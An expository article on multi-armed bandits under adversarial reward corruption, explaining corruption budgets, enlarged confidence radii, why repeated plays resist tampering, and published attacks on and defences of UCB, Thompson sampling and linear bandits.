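# How repeated sampling protects a learner's estimates from adversarial corruption

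## What goes wrong when an adversary can alter a learner's rewards?

A multi-armed bandit is a model in which a learner, usually an algorithm, repeatedly picks one option from a fixed list and sees the reward for that option only. The name comes from slot machines, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the subject back to work by Thompson in 1933. More recent research studies what happens when an adversary tampers with the rewards before the learner sees them. Ordinary bandit algorithms need a defence against this, because an adversary can ruin them by altering a tiny share of the rewards. One of the main defences is to take the same action many times and average the results, since a fixed amount of tampering changes an average of many rewards less than an average of a few.

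### The bandit problem

Suppose an advertising platform picks one advert for each page view and earns money when the visitor clicks. Each advert has its own click probability, which the platform does not know. The adverts are the *actions* (many papers say arms). Showing an advert once is a *play* of that action (papers also say pull or sample). A click is a reward of 1 and no click is a reward of 0. Write K for the number of actions, μ(a) for the mean reward of action a, and T for the *horizon*, the total number of rounds. Each round then runs as follows:

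1. The learner chooses an action, possibly at random.
2. The environment draws a reward from that action's fixed distribution.
3. The learner observes this reward, and learns nothing about what the other actions would have paid.

The *gap* of an action, written Δ, is the difference between the best action's mean reward and its own. If one advert gets clicks 60% of the time and another 30%, the second has a gap of 0.3, and every play of it costs the platform 0.3 clicks on average. *Regret* adds these losses up over all rounds:

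Regret = Σₜ [μ(best action) − μ(action played in round t)]

A learner that knew the click rates would have zero regret. In practice, it has to learn them by playing the adverts, and each time it plays a worse advert to learn more (exploring), it misses a chance to play the one that looks best so far (exploiting). A learner that explores too little may settle on the wrong advert for the rest of the horizon, while one that explores too much keeps playing worse adverts for information it no longer needs.

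### Noise and corruption

Clicks vary randomly even when no adversary alters them. The 60% advert may go five page views without a click. This random variation, called *noise*, has mean zero and is independent from round to round, so the errors tend to cancel and the average of many plays settles near the true click rate.

Click fraud works differently. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a bot that keeps making searches which trigger a certain advert and then never clicks on it. The advert's measured click rate drops, and a competitor's advert takes its place. Those missing clicks do not cancel out, because somebody chose them all to push in one direction. *Corruption* is the name for such changes, and the observed reward becomes a sum of three parts:

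observed reward = μ(a) + noise + corruption

Rewards can also be corrupted without anyone intending harm. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant whose ratings fall for a while because of construction next door. In the mathematics, every such disturbance is treated as the work of an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm. This is a pessimistic assumption for accidental disturbances, but it means that guarantees also cover them. Click fraud and fake ratings still motivate current work, such as Di and Gu (2026), *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*.

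Regret can be calculated from either the true rewards or the corrupted ones. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) argue for using the true rewards in cases like click fraud, where the platform has no interest in doing well on fake traffic. The choice makes little difference to the guarantees in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) note there that the two versions of regret differ by at most a constant multiple of the total corruption, and their guarantees already contain a term at least that large.

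### Two adversaries and two budgets

If an adversary could rewrite every reward, the learner could learn nothing, so theorists limit the total size of the adversary's changes to a *corruption budget* C. What counts towards this total depends on when the adversary acts.

A *weak adversary* fixes its changes for a round before seeing which action the learner draws. It can still know a great deal. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues it sees the whole history, the probabilities with which the learner is about to choose, and the reward that each action would have paid in that round. Only the draw itself stays hidden. Writing cₜ(a) for the change it prepares for action a in round t, its budget limits the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action:

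Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)| ≤ C  (weak)

*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) states the weak budget the same way for a learner whose available actions vary from round to round.

A *strong adversary* waits. It sees the chosen action first, and in the model of Bogunovic and colleagues the noise as well, and then decides whether to change the reward and by how much. Its budget limits the sum of changes to the rewards of played actions, where aₜ is the action played in round t:

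Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)| ≤ C  (strong)

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the strong and weak adversaries can be seen as differing in how their corruption is counted. A strong adversary loses nothing by planning in advance what it would do to each action, then making only the change planned for the action the learner plays. Both adversaries therefore draw up the same kind of plan, but the strong one's budget falls by the change it makes, while the weak one's falls by the largest change in the plan, whether or not the learner plays that action. Suppose the adversary is ready to erase a click on advert A in each of 100 rounds, and the learner shows A in ten of them. If all ten of those visitors would have clicked, the strong budget falls by 10, while the weak budget can fall by as much as 100.

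For the same plan, the strong total is never larger than the weak total, so a regret guarantee against a strong adversary with budget C also holds against a weak one. The distinction matters only when the learner randomises. If the learner's choices follow a fixed rule, a weak adversary can work out the next action from the history and prepare a change for that action alone, so the two totals are equal. A strong adversary has an advantage against a randomising learner because it can leave rewards unchanged until the learner draws an action it rarely samples.

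The names for these adversaries vary between papers. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call the adversary described above as weak "medium" and keep "weak" for an oblivious adversary, which does not react to the learner's choices. They also use "corruption" for what the medium adversary does and "attack" for what the strong one does. Di and Gu, like Liu and colleagues, use "weak" and "strong" as defined here. Comparing regret bounds across papers requires checking how each paper defines C, because the letter can stand for either sum.

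### How a few altered rewards remove the best action

Standard algorithms handle noise by attaching a margin of error to each average. The *confidence radius* is the distance within which the true mean lies from the estimate with high probability. Let n(a) be the *repetition count* of action a, the number of plays that enter its average. For rewards between 0 and 1, a usual choice of radius is

√( log(2KT/δ) / n(a) )

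where δ is the probability of error that the learner accepts. The radius shrinks as the plays accumulate, but slowly: halving it takes four times as many.

*Elimination* algorithms play all remaining actions in turn and compare their averages. Once one average exceeds another by more than the sum of the two radii, the learner permanently drops the action with the lower average, because with high probability it is not the best. This works well without corruption. An action with gap Δ is dropped after a number of plays proportional to log(T)/Δ², and each play adds Δ to the regret, so the action's total regret is proportional to log(T)/Δ.

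The *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB, uses the same averages and radii but never eliminates an action. In each round it adds each action's radius to its average and plays the action with the highest total. It can therefore choose an action because its average is high or because it has been played only a few times. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) compares the two algorithms and identifies the difference as the list of active actions, which shrinks under elimination but stays complete under UCB.

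Both radii account only for noise, which leaves the learner vulnerable to corrupted rewards. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can make an elimination algorithm drop the best action by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to log T. The learner never plays that action again, so no later evidence can correct the mistake.

An example shows how lopsided the exchange is. Suppose the two adverts have click rates of 60% and 30% (far too high for real adverts, but convenient), the horizon is 10,000 rounds, and δ = 0.05. Without corruption, the elimination algorithm needs about 600 plays of each advert before the confidence radii are small enough to separate them. It then drops the 30% advert, after losing about 180 clicks by showing it.

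Now suppose the adversary erases every click on the better advert. The learner sees an average reward of 0 for that advert and roughly 0.3 for the worse one, and it drops the better advert after about 600 plays of each. By then the adversary has changed about 360 rewards, because the other plays of the better advert drew no click to erase. The adversary can then stop interfering, and the learner still shows the worse advert until the horizon, for a total regret of around 2,800 clicks. With a horizon of one million, the adversary erases about 485 clicks and the learner's regret is about 300,000. The number of erased clicks grows with the logarithm of the horizon T, while the regret grows in proportion to T.

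UCB keeps the better advert on its list but can still stop playing it. If the radius depends on T rather than the current round, as in the formula above, the learner in the 10,000-round example stops returning to the better advert after about 150 corrupted plays. By then the advert's average is zero and its radius has shrunk to 0.3, so its total is 0.3, and the other advert's total will very likely stay above that. The adversary has erased only about 90 clicks.

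### Why some loss is unavoidable

No algorithm can escape corruption entirely, as a short argument from Lykouris and colleagues shows. In their example, every visitor clicks one advert and nobody clicks the other, so the gap is 1. For the first C rounds the adversary makes the two look identical, for example by erasing every click. The learner sees a zero whichever advert it shows, so it can only guess, and it loses C/2 clicks on average. Bogunovic and colleagues run the same argument for a learner that knows C in advance. Knowing C does not help, because the learner must still choose an action in every corrupted round and cannot tell which one is right.

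The learner's loss does not depend on the size of the gap between the two actions' rewards. If the gap is Δ, the adversary only needs to lower the better action's reward by Δ per round to hide the difference, so its budget of C lasts C/Δ rounds. The learner guesses wrong in half of those rounds on average and loses Δ each time, so its total loss is C/2, the same as when the gap is 1.

Gupta and colleagues give a version of the argument in which the adversary avoids the long run of zeros that might make a careful learner suspicious. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and, on heads, swaps the rewards of the two adverts. The expected total corruption is C. Both adverts then appear to have a 50% click rate, so the learner can't tell from the data which is better. The regret is still of order C.

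A strong adversary can force a larger loss than this when there are many actions. In a construction by Wang and colleagues, one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, and the learner does not know which action is the good one. Whenever the learner plays the good action, the adversary changes the reward to zero. It uses no budget on other plays, so its budget lasts until the learner has played the good action C times. Because the learner sees only zeros, it must play every action C times before it can rule any of them out. After CK/2 rounds, at least half of the actions have been played no more than C times, and if the good action is among them, the learner has lost about CK/2 in reward. The unavoidable loss against a strong adversary is therefore of order KC. A weak adversary uses budget in every round in which it prepares a change, whether or not the change takes effect,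 so the added loss can stay at order C if the learner knows the budget.

These floors are far below what the elimination algorithm lost. With two adverts and a budget of 485 erased clicks, the unavoidable loss derived from identical-looking rewards is about 240 clicks, while the algorithm lost 300,000 in the million-round example. Nearly all of that loss comes from how the algorithm uses its data. It permanently eliminates an advert after about 800 plays of each, few enough for the adversary to corrupt every play that matters, and its confidence radius does not account for corruption.

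## Why does repeating an action make its estimate harder to corrupt?

Suppose someone answers yes/no questions but may lie up to k times. A questioner can learn the true answer to one question by asking it 2k + 1 times and taking the majority answer, because at most k answers are lies and at least k + 1 are true. For example, the questioner must ask three times if one lie is possible and 21 times if ten are. Asking 2k times is not enough, because k lies could tie with k true answers.

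In *Searching games with errors*, Pelc (2002) traces such problems to Alfréd Rényi, who in 1961 described a guessing game in which a given percentage of the answers are wrong. Stanisław Ulam proposed a similar game in his 1976 autobiography, apparently without knowing of Rényi's. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other must find it by asking yes/no questions, which the first may answer falsely once or twice. This is now called the Rényi–Ulam game.

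Repeating every question in Ulam's game is wasteful. Without lies, finding a number among a million takes 20 questions, since each answer can halve the range. If one answer may be a lie, asking each question three times raises the total to 60. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) gives the optimal number of questions for M possible objects and up to k lies as roughly log₂ M + k log₂ log₂ M, which is about 24 for a million numbers and one lie. The paper's strategy saves questions by using later answers to check earlier ones. A lie sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and after that the true answers nearly all point the same way. The questioner repeats the doubtful question 2k + 1 times only after seeing such an unlikely run.

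A bandit learner with unrelated actions cannot use the results of one action to check its estimate for another. For example, the click rate of one advert gives no information about the click rate of another. The learner therefore has to protect each action's estimate by repeating that action.

### From majority votes to averages

In the yes/no game, the majority vote shows that the minority answers are lies. Clicks are noisy, so a bandit learner cannot tell whether a click was erased or the user never clicked. It can still limit how much erased clicks distort its estimate overall.

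Let the learner play action a n times and average what it observes. Each observed reward is the true mean plus noise plus corruption, so

average = μ(a) + (sum of the noise)/n + (sum of the corruption)/n

The sizes of all the adversary's changes add up to at most C. The worst case is that the adversary makes every change to this one action and pushes them all in the same direction, which moves the average by C/n. For the noise, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, applies to n independent rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean. Adding the two terms gives

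|average − μ(a)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + C/n

The right-hand side, called an *enlarged confidence radius*, is the ordinary radius for noise plus the largest shift the budget allows. Lykouris and colleagues introduced a radius of this form for bandits, and robust elimination algorithms use it in place of the ordinary one.

The bound holds even against a strong adversary, who sees both the action and the noise before altering the reward. Wang and colleagues prove this by considering the average the learner would have computed from the unaltered rewards. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between this clean average and the true mean, neither of which the adversary can influence. The observed average differs from the clean one by at most C/n, whatever the adversary knew, because the adversary's changes total at most C and are averaged over n rewards.

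The adversary has some influence on n because the learner uses altered rewards to decide what to play next. Wang and colleagues therefore require the noise bound to hold for every action and every possible number of plays at once. They allow an error probability of δ/(KT) for each combination, which is why KT appears inside the logarithm of the radius that elimination algorithms use. The simpler formula above is for a single action and a number of plays fixed in advance.

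### What it costs to move an average

To move an average of n rewards by Δ, an adversary must make changes that add up to nΔ, so the total change required grows in proportion to the number of plays. For example, lowering an advert's measured click rate by 0.3 takes 30 erased clicks after 100 plays, 300 after 1,000 and 3,000 after 10,000.

The majority vote follows the same rule. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the average of truthful answers is exactly 0 or 1. To flip the majority, the liar must move the average past ½. With 2k + 1 answers, that takes more than (2k + 1)/2 = k + ½ lies, but the liar can tell only k.

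In the earlier example with two adverts, the elimination algorithm dropped the 60% advert after about 600 plays because the adversary had erased all of its roughly 360 clicks. A budget of 360 spread over 600 plays can move an average by 0.6, so the observed click rate of zero was still consistent with a true rate of 60%. If the learner had waited for 6,000 plays of that advert, the same 360 erased clicks would have lowered the average only from 0.60 to 0.54. The adversary would have had to erase about 1,800 clicks to make the advert look as bad as its 30% rival.

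An adversary needs little corruption to hide rare rewards. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) contains a lower-bound argument in which a reward of 1 occurs with probability p, and the adversary uses one unit of its corruption budget to replace each such reward. Over n plays this takes np units on average. If np is at most a quarter of the budget, the budget covers every replacement with probability at least 3/4. For an advert with a more realistic click rate of 2%, the adversary can erase every click in 1,000 plays with about 20 units, compared with 600 for the 60% advert. The corruption needed is still nΔ, but Δ is small, so each play adds less protection when the learner needs to detect small differences.

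### When tampering becomes smaller than noise

As the number of repetitions n grows, the noise term shrinks like 1/√n and the corruption term like 1/n, so the corruption term eventually becomes the smaller of the two, even if it starts out much larger.

Take rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of C = 50 and 95% confidence, so that δ = 0.05 and ln(2/δ) ≈ 3.69.

| Plays of the action (n) | Noise term | Corruption term (C/n) | Enlarged radius |
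|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.05 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.019 |

After 100 plays, the estimate is nearly useless, and most of the uncertainty comes from possible tampering. After 1,000 plays, possible tampering and random noise contribute close to equal amounts. After 10,000 plays, possible tampering accounts for about a quarter of the uncertainty.

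The crossover is where the two terms are equal:

C/n = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 2C²/ln(2/δ)

For a corruption budget of C = 50, the corruption and noise terms are equal at about 1,355 plays, where each is about 0.037. After more plays than that, the adversary can shift the average by less than the margin the learner already allows for chance. The number of plays needed grows with the square of the budget, so doubling C to 100 raises it to about 5,400. After 10,000 plays of one action, the corruption term is larger than the noise term only if the budget exceeds about 136.

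"Smaller than the noise" here means smaller than a 95% margin, which is wider than the typical random error. The standard deviation of an average of n rewards between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5/√n. If we use that bound as the noise instead, the crossover comes at n = 4C², or 10,000 plays for a budget of 50. With either measure, the corruption pushes the estimate in a single direction, so a small bias remains after the crossover.

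The number of extra plays the learner needs because of tampering depends on the accuracy it wants. If the enlarged radius must be at most ε and each term is allowed half of that, the noise term requires 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² plays and the corruption term requires 2C/ε. For ε = 0.1 and the same budget of C = 50, noise requires about 740 plays and corruption 1,000, so the learner has to play the action more often than it would without tampering. For ε = 0.02, noise requires about 18,400 plays and corruption only 5,000, so the plays needed for noise are already enough to cover corruption. The two requirements are equal at ε = ln(2/δ)/C, which is about 0.07 here.

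### Why the plays must be of the same action

In C/n, n is the number of plays that enter one average. A learner with 10,000 rounds and 100 adverts can show each advert 100 times, so n is 100 for each. The adversary can still use its whole budget of 50 units on the best advert and make a 60% click rate look like 10%. If the learner had played that advert 10,000 times, the same 50 units would have lowered its measured rate only from 60% to 59.5%.

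The adversary cannot shift the averages of all 100 adverts by 0.5 at once. Spreading 50 units evenly would move each average by only 0.005. But the learner does not observe where the units went, so it has to allow for a shift of 0.5 in every estimate. Bogunovic and colleagues do this in their proof for linear bandits, where each action's mean reward is a weighted sum of its known features. They assume that the corruption of each action could be as large as the full budget C, and divide C by that action's number of plays. The action with the fewest plays then determines the size of the corruption term, so their algorithm plays each action it selects at least a minimum number of times.

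Repeating an action makes its estimate harder to corrupt because every play has the same true mean. Adding plays leaves that mean unchanged but spreads the adversary's fixed budget over more rewards, so the adversary can shift the average less. Averaging the rewards of different adverts together would also make the result harder to corrupt, but it would estimate the click rate of the mixture, and the learner needs to know which advert is better.

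Splitting an action's plays across several averages also weakens the protection. Suppose the learner plays an advert 1,000 times but computes ten separate averages of 100 plays each, and drops the advert as soon as one average looks bad. The adversary can use its whole budget on one block of 100 and move that average by 0.5, while the same budget would move a single average of all 1,000 plays by 0.05. The plays do not have to be consecutive, as long as they all enter the same average before the learner decides.

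A learner still needs to repeat actions when it uses the rewards of some actions to predict those of others. In *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022) study a model that predicts an action's reward from the rewards of similar actions. Before fitting the model to a block of rounds, their algorithm replaces each reward with the action's average reward in that block. The adversary then has to corrupt this average to hide the action's true value.

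In their bound, the error from corruption is proportional to

C√u / u_min

where u is the number of plays in the block and u_min is the number of plays of the least-played action. The bound multiplies this by the model's own uncertainty about the action in question. Consider a block of 10,000 plays and leave constants aside. With 20 actions played 500 times each, the factor in front of C is 0.2. With 1,000 actions played ten times each, it is 10. An earlier bound by three of the same researchers, which did not average repeated plays, had a constant in that place. Averaging therefore improves on the earlier bound only when every selected action gets more than about √u plays, which is 100 in this example.

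### Conditions for the C/n bound

The bound holds only if the adversary's total budget stays fixed as plays accumulate. If bots make up 1% of all page views, the number of corrupted rewards grows with n, and the adversary can shift the average by 0.01 after a thousand plays or a million. Likewise, in the Rényi–Ulam game, the questioner can always win by asking enough questions when the number of lies is fixed. Dagan and colleagues report that when the limit is instead a fraction of all the answers, a questioner who can adapt each question to earlier answers is guaranteed to find the hidden object only if that fraction is below one third.

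The form of Hoeffding's inequality used here requires rewards between 0 and 1, although similar bounds hold for unbounded noise whose extreme values are rare enough. If the budget C limits the summed size of the changes, the C/n term holds even if some changes are huge. Some papers instead use C to count corrupted rounds, and then the C/n term requires bounded rewards. In *Taming the Monster Every Context*, a 2026 paper on bandits whose rewards depend on changing circumstances, the adversary may set the rewards as it likes in up to C rounds. If rewards had no bound, one such round could move an average by any amount. With rewards between 0 and 1, each corrupted round changes a reward by at most 1, so the changes add up to at most C and the same bound applies.

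A learner can enforce such a limit by *clipping*, which means replacing any observation outside the possible range with the nearest value inside it. In Di and Gu's setting, the true reward plus noise always lies between −2 and 2, and they note that clipping observations to that range limits the effective corruption in any round to 4, however large the original change. Clipping does not help against changes that stay within the range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary with a budget of 50 can still rewrite the first 50 plays completely, and C/n is at least 1 during those plays, so the bound does not exclude any possible error.

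The true mean also has to stay the same throughout. Suppose visitors grow tired of an advert and its click rate falls from 60% to 40%. After 10,000 plays at the old rate, the learner needs another 10,000 at the new rate before its average falls to 50%. The many plays that protect the average from an adversary also make it change slowly when the true mean changes.

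## Why are rarely tried actions the cheapest to attack?

To shift the average reward from n plays of an action by Δ, an adversary must change the rewards by a total of nΔ, so rarely tried actions take less corruption to attack. The learner determines n by choosing which actions to play. A good bandit algorithm plays an action less and less once it looks bad, since each further play would probably add to the regret. If an adversary makes the best action look bad, the learner will therefore stop playing it, which leaves few further rewards to alter.

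In the earlier example with two adverts, an adversary who erases clicks on the better one has to corrupt only the rounds where the learner shows it, while the platform loses clicks only in rounds where the learner shows the worse one. Adding fake clicks to the worse advert would take much more corruption. If it worked, the learner would show that advert in nearly every round, and the adversary would have to keep adding clicks to hold its average up, so the total corruption would grow in proportion to the horizon T.

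### Attacks whose cost grows with log T

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gave the first systematic account of this weakness. Its adversary is strong and can change a reward by any amount. The adversary succeeds if the learner plays a *target action*, which is not the best one, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The cost of the attack is the total size of the changes. A strong adversary is plausible in large commercial systems, where one component often records the action and another attaches the reward later, so anyone who controls the second component sees both.

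The simplest case is an adversary who knows the mean rewards. Whenever the learner plays an action other than the target, the adversary lowers the reward by that action's advantage over the target plus a small margin. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target has the highest mean reward. If its regret over T rounds normally grows like log T, it plays each of the other actions only about log T times, so the total change the adversary makes to the rewards also grows like log T. A learner that performs better without corruption plays these actions less often, so the adversary has fewer rewards to alter.

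In practice the adversary does not know the means either. Subtracting the same amount every time works only if that amount exceeds the largest advantage any action has over the target, which is unknown. Jun and colleagues' adversary instead estimates the means from the rewards it sees, and lowers the averages of the other actions far enough to allow for estimation error. This requires little extra corruption, since they show that the average change per play of an action is at most that action's advantage over the target plus a few confidence radii, which shrink as plays accumulate.

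They work out the cost for two algorithms. The first, *ε-greedy*, usually plays the action with the highest average, but with a small probability it picks an action at random. A common choice makes this probability proportional to 1/t in round t, so that the learner makes about log T random plays of each action over the whole horizon. The adversary cannot prevent these plays. It can only make sure that the target has the highest average in all other rounds. Leaving constants aside, its cost is

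(sum of the other actions' gaps to the target) × log T + σK√(log T)

where σ measures the spread of the noise. In a simulation with two actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner played the worse action 9,994 times under attack and six times without. The six remaining plays of the better action are about what the random exploration alone would produce.

The second algorithm is UCB, which has no random plays. Jun and colleagues use a confidence radius of 3σ√(log t / n). Suppose the adversary holds the better action's average a distance m below the target's. The learner plays the target almost all the time, so the target's radius is close to zero, and the learner returns to the better action only while

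3σ√(log T / n) > m

This allows about 9σ² log T / m² plays, or roughly 145 in ten million rounds if m equals σ. A larger m allows fewer.

In a simulation of UCB with ten million rounds, the learner played the target action in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Most of the total change the adversary made to the rewards came near the start, when it lowered the better action's average so far that the target looked best for a very long time afterwards.

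### Fewer plays make a cheaper attack

Pulling the average down further costs more per play but leaves fewer plays to pay for. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, estimates how these two effects balance. If the learner plays the better action n times in total, the adversary must lower its average by the gap Δ plus a radius of 3σ√(log T / n). Multiplying by n gives a cost of roughly

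nΔ + 3σ√(n log T)

Both terms grow with n, so the adversary needs the least corruption when the learner plays the better action as few times as possible. With a million rounds and Δ = σ = 1, the formula gives a total corruption of about 211 if the learner plays that action a hundred times, 45 if ten times and 12 if once.

Jun and colleagues had already noticed that an adversary who knows the horizon can bring the cost down to the order of √(log T). They left open whether this is possible without knowing it. Zuo shows that it is. The published version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), puts the cost at the order of

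Kσ√(log T) + (sum of the other actions' gaps to the target)

up to factors of log log T. The learner plays each non-target action about ½ log log T times at most, which rounds up to two in a million rounds. Zuo finds a similar cost for *Thompson sampling*, an algorithm that draws a random value for each action from a bell curve around its average and plays the action with the highest draw. The curve narrows as plays accumulate, so uncertain actions get a chance in the same way as under UCB.

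Zuo's simulations use two actions and a million rounds. With σ = 1, the total size of the adversary's changes was:

| Gap between the actions | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 360.3 | 16.8 | 20.6 |

The attack cost rises sharply with the gap in the first column and barely changes in the other two. Each play of the better action adds the gap, plus an amount for the radius, to the attack cost, so the rise in cost per unit of gap is roughly the number of plays. By this estimate, the learner played the better action more than a hundred times under the older attack. Under Zuo's attacks, it played that action at most twice.

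### How little can an attack cost?

Zuo also proved the first lower bounds on the cost of an attack. For UCB with two actions and a long enough horizon, an adversary who spends less than

Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1

fails with probability at least 0.9, in the sense that the learner plays the better action in more than 1/26 of all rounds. The argument looks at the last round in which the learner played the target. In that round the better action's average plus radius must have been below the target's, and the adversary had to pay for the difference. Even if the learner had played the better action only once, the radius made that difference at least of order √(log T).

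The bound grows at the same rate as the total corruption the attack uses, so no adversary can achieve a slower growth rate against UCB. But the constants differ widely. For Δ = σ = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.8, while the simulated attack used 15.9. The bound is therefore better evidence of how the required corruption grows than of how much an attack would actually need.

Thompson sampling has a lower bound of the same order. For ε-greedy the bound is higher, at cΔ log T / 6, where c sets the rate of random exploration. It is higher because ε-greedy occasionally tries every action at random, however low its average, and the adversary must lower the reward by about Δ each time. UCB stops returning to an action whose average is low enough, so an adversary can make it abandon the action with one or two large changes.

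More random exploration further increases the corruption an attacker needs. If the learner always gives each action a fixed share of the rounds, the number of plays behind every average grows in proportion to T, and a corruption budget that grows more slowly than T eventually has little effect. Zuo proposes a defence of this kind, but it cannot meet the usual goal of regret that grows more slowly than T, because the learner never stops playing bad actions.

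### What changes when rewards have limits

The most efficient attacks on UCB depend on very large changes. A single change of 12 units is possible only if rewards have no upper or lower limit, and Jun and colleagues say that bounded rewards need a new analysis. An adversary who erases clicks can lower a reward by at most 1, so it took dozens of erased clicks to turn UCB away from the better advert in the earlier example.

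*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with tighter limits on the adversary. The learner starts with a log of earlier plays, as a shop's new recommendation system might. The adversary can add fake records to this log before the learner starts, but can do nothing once it is running. Each fake record names an action and a reward within the valid range, such as a five-star rating. The paper measures an attack by the number of fake records added, whatever rewards they contain.

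Under UCB, a rarely tried action is now a problem for the adversary. It has a wide confidence radius, so the learner will try it after deployment, and the rewards it then sees are genuine. The adversary has to prevent this by adding enough fake plays to make the radius small. Suppose the target's average is a distance ρ above the lowest possible reward. Even if a competitor's average is at the very bottom, the learner will keep away from it only if

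3σ√(log T / n) ≤ ρ

The log must therefore hold at least 9σ² log T / ρ² plays of each competitor.

If the target's mean is well above the lowest reward, ρ can be a fixed number and the attack takes on the order of K log T / ρ² fake records. A target close to the lowest reward takes many more, because the adversary has almost no room to push the competitors below it and must also raise the target's average. After deployment the learner plays the target in nearly every round, and the genuine low rewards it collects dilute the fake ones. With rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the average up by ρ over T rounds takes about ρT fake records.

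A larger ρ makes the competitors cheaper to suppress and the target more expensive to promote. Zeng and colleagues find that the cheapest balance spends two thirds of the records on the target and one third on all the competitors together. The total is of order

T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3)

and they prove that no attack that makes UCB choose such a target in every round can do with fewer, up to constants. For ten actions, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, their leading term comes to about 124,000 fake records, or an eighth of the horizon. Most of this is the price of moving an average that a very large number of genuine plays will enter.

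Each genuine record already in the log raises the number of fake records needed to pull a competitor's average down. Lowering an average to 0.1, for instance, takes nine zeros for every genuine reward of 1. But a genuine record also narrows the competitor's confidence radius, which saves the adversary one fake record. For a fixed ρ, their formula implies that the first effect is larger whenever the competitor's genuine average is above the level the adversary needs to push it to, as it will be for any popular action.

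More genuine records of the target can instead make the attack easier. With only a few, the adversary can't rule out that the target's mean is at the very bottom, so it has to use extra corruption to promote the target to be safe. More records may show that the mean is high enough without promotion. The rates above assume only a handful of genuine records per action, and Zeng and colleagues leave larger logs as an open question.

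One test of the attack used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with ratings of four stars or more counted as a reward of 1 and the rest as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, and its competitors were the films with the most ratings. Each film started with five genuine records. In every run, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after deployment.

For comparison, another attack worked during deployment and set the rewards of *Glitter*'s competitors to zero. After a million rounds with ten films, the learner was still choosing other films nearly half the time. *Glitter*'s average reward is only about 0.016, so even a competitor that always receives zero looks barely worse. The usual asymmetry depends on the learner choosing the better actions less often, and such a small difference gave it little reason to do so.

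All of this assumes that the learner treats every record in its log as accurate. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether filtering or discounting old records would help.

### When shared structure blocks a cheap attack

In the examples so far, lowering one action's rewards doesn't change the learner's estimates for the others. In a linear bandit, the actions share features, so the rewards of one action also provide information about the rest. This can make it impossible for an attack to succeed with little corruption, even if the learner has no defence.

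Suppose an advert's click rate is proportional to its size, and the learner knows this but not the exact proportion. A small advert gets clicks 20% of the time and one twice as large gets 40%. The adversary wants the learner to show the small one. To keep the total corruption low, the adversary has to leave the small advert's clicks alone, because the learner will be showing that advert in nearly every round. But the learner can use those genuine clicks to work out the proportion, and so the click rate of the large advert. Whenever the adversary erases clicks on the large advert, later clicks on the small one raise the learner's estimate for the large one again, and the learner goes back to showing it. The adversary therefore has to keep erasing clicks.

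*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) turns this into a general test. The learner in a linear bandit must learn the weight of each feature, and an attack can succeed with little corruption only if some other set of weights gives the target the same reward as before and every other action a lower reward than the target. The adversary can then alter rewards to match the false weights, and doesn't need to change anything when the learner plays the target. In the example with the two adverts, there is only one weight, and the small advert's click rate determines it. If every action had its own feature, the adversary could lower the other actions' weights separately, as in an ordinary bandit.

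*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to *linear Markov decision processes*, where an action also influences the situation the learner faces next, and both the rewards and the transitions are linear in known features. The adversary now has a target *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The test is whether false weights exist that make the target policy's action have the highest total future reward, by some positive margin, in every situation the policy reaches. These weights must leave the rewards along the policy's own path unchanged.

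If such weights exist, an adversary who knows the true model can impose the target policy on any low-regret learner with total corruption that grows more slowly than T. If they do not, the corruption required grows in proportion to T, even against a standard learner with no protection. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove this second result only for LSVI-UCB, a relative of UCB, so it does not show that every learner is safe. The test also covers only one target policy at a time, and a problem that rules out one target may still let an adversary impose another with corruption that grows more slowly than T.

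Researchers tried the test on three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged robot run, driving a car up a hill, and balancing a pendulum upright. None of these tasks is linear, so they first trained a model to find features that make each one approximately linear. When the test predicted a cheap attack, the learner adopted the adversary's policy in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted no cheap attack, the learner failed to adopt the policy in 88% to 93% of cases.

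These are good predictions for an approximate model, but the guarantee applies to the learned features, not the original task. Because training is partly random, the same task could turn out vulnerable in one training run and robust in another.

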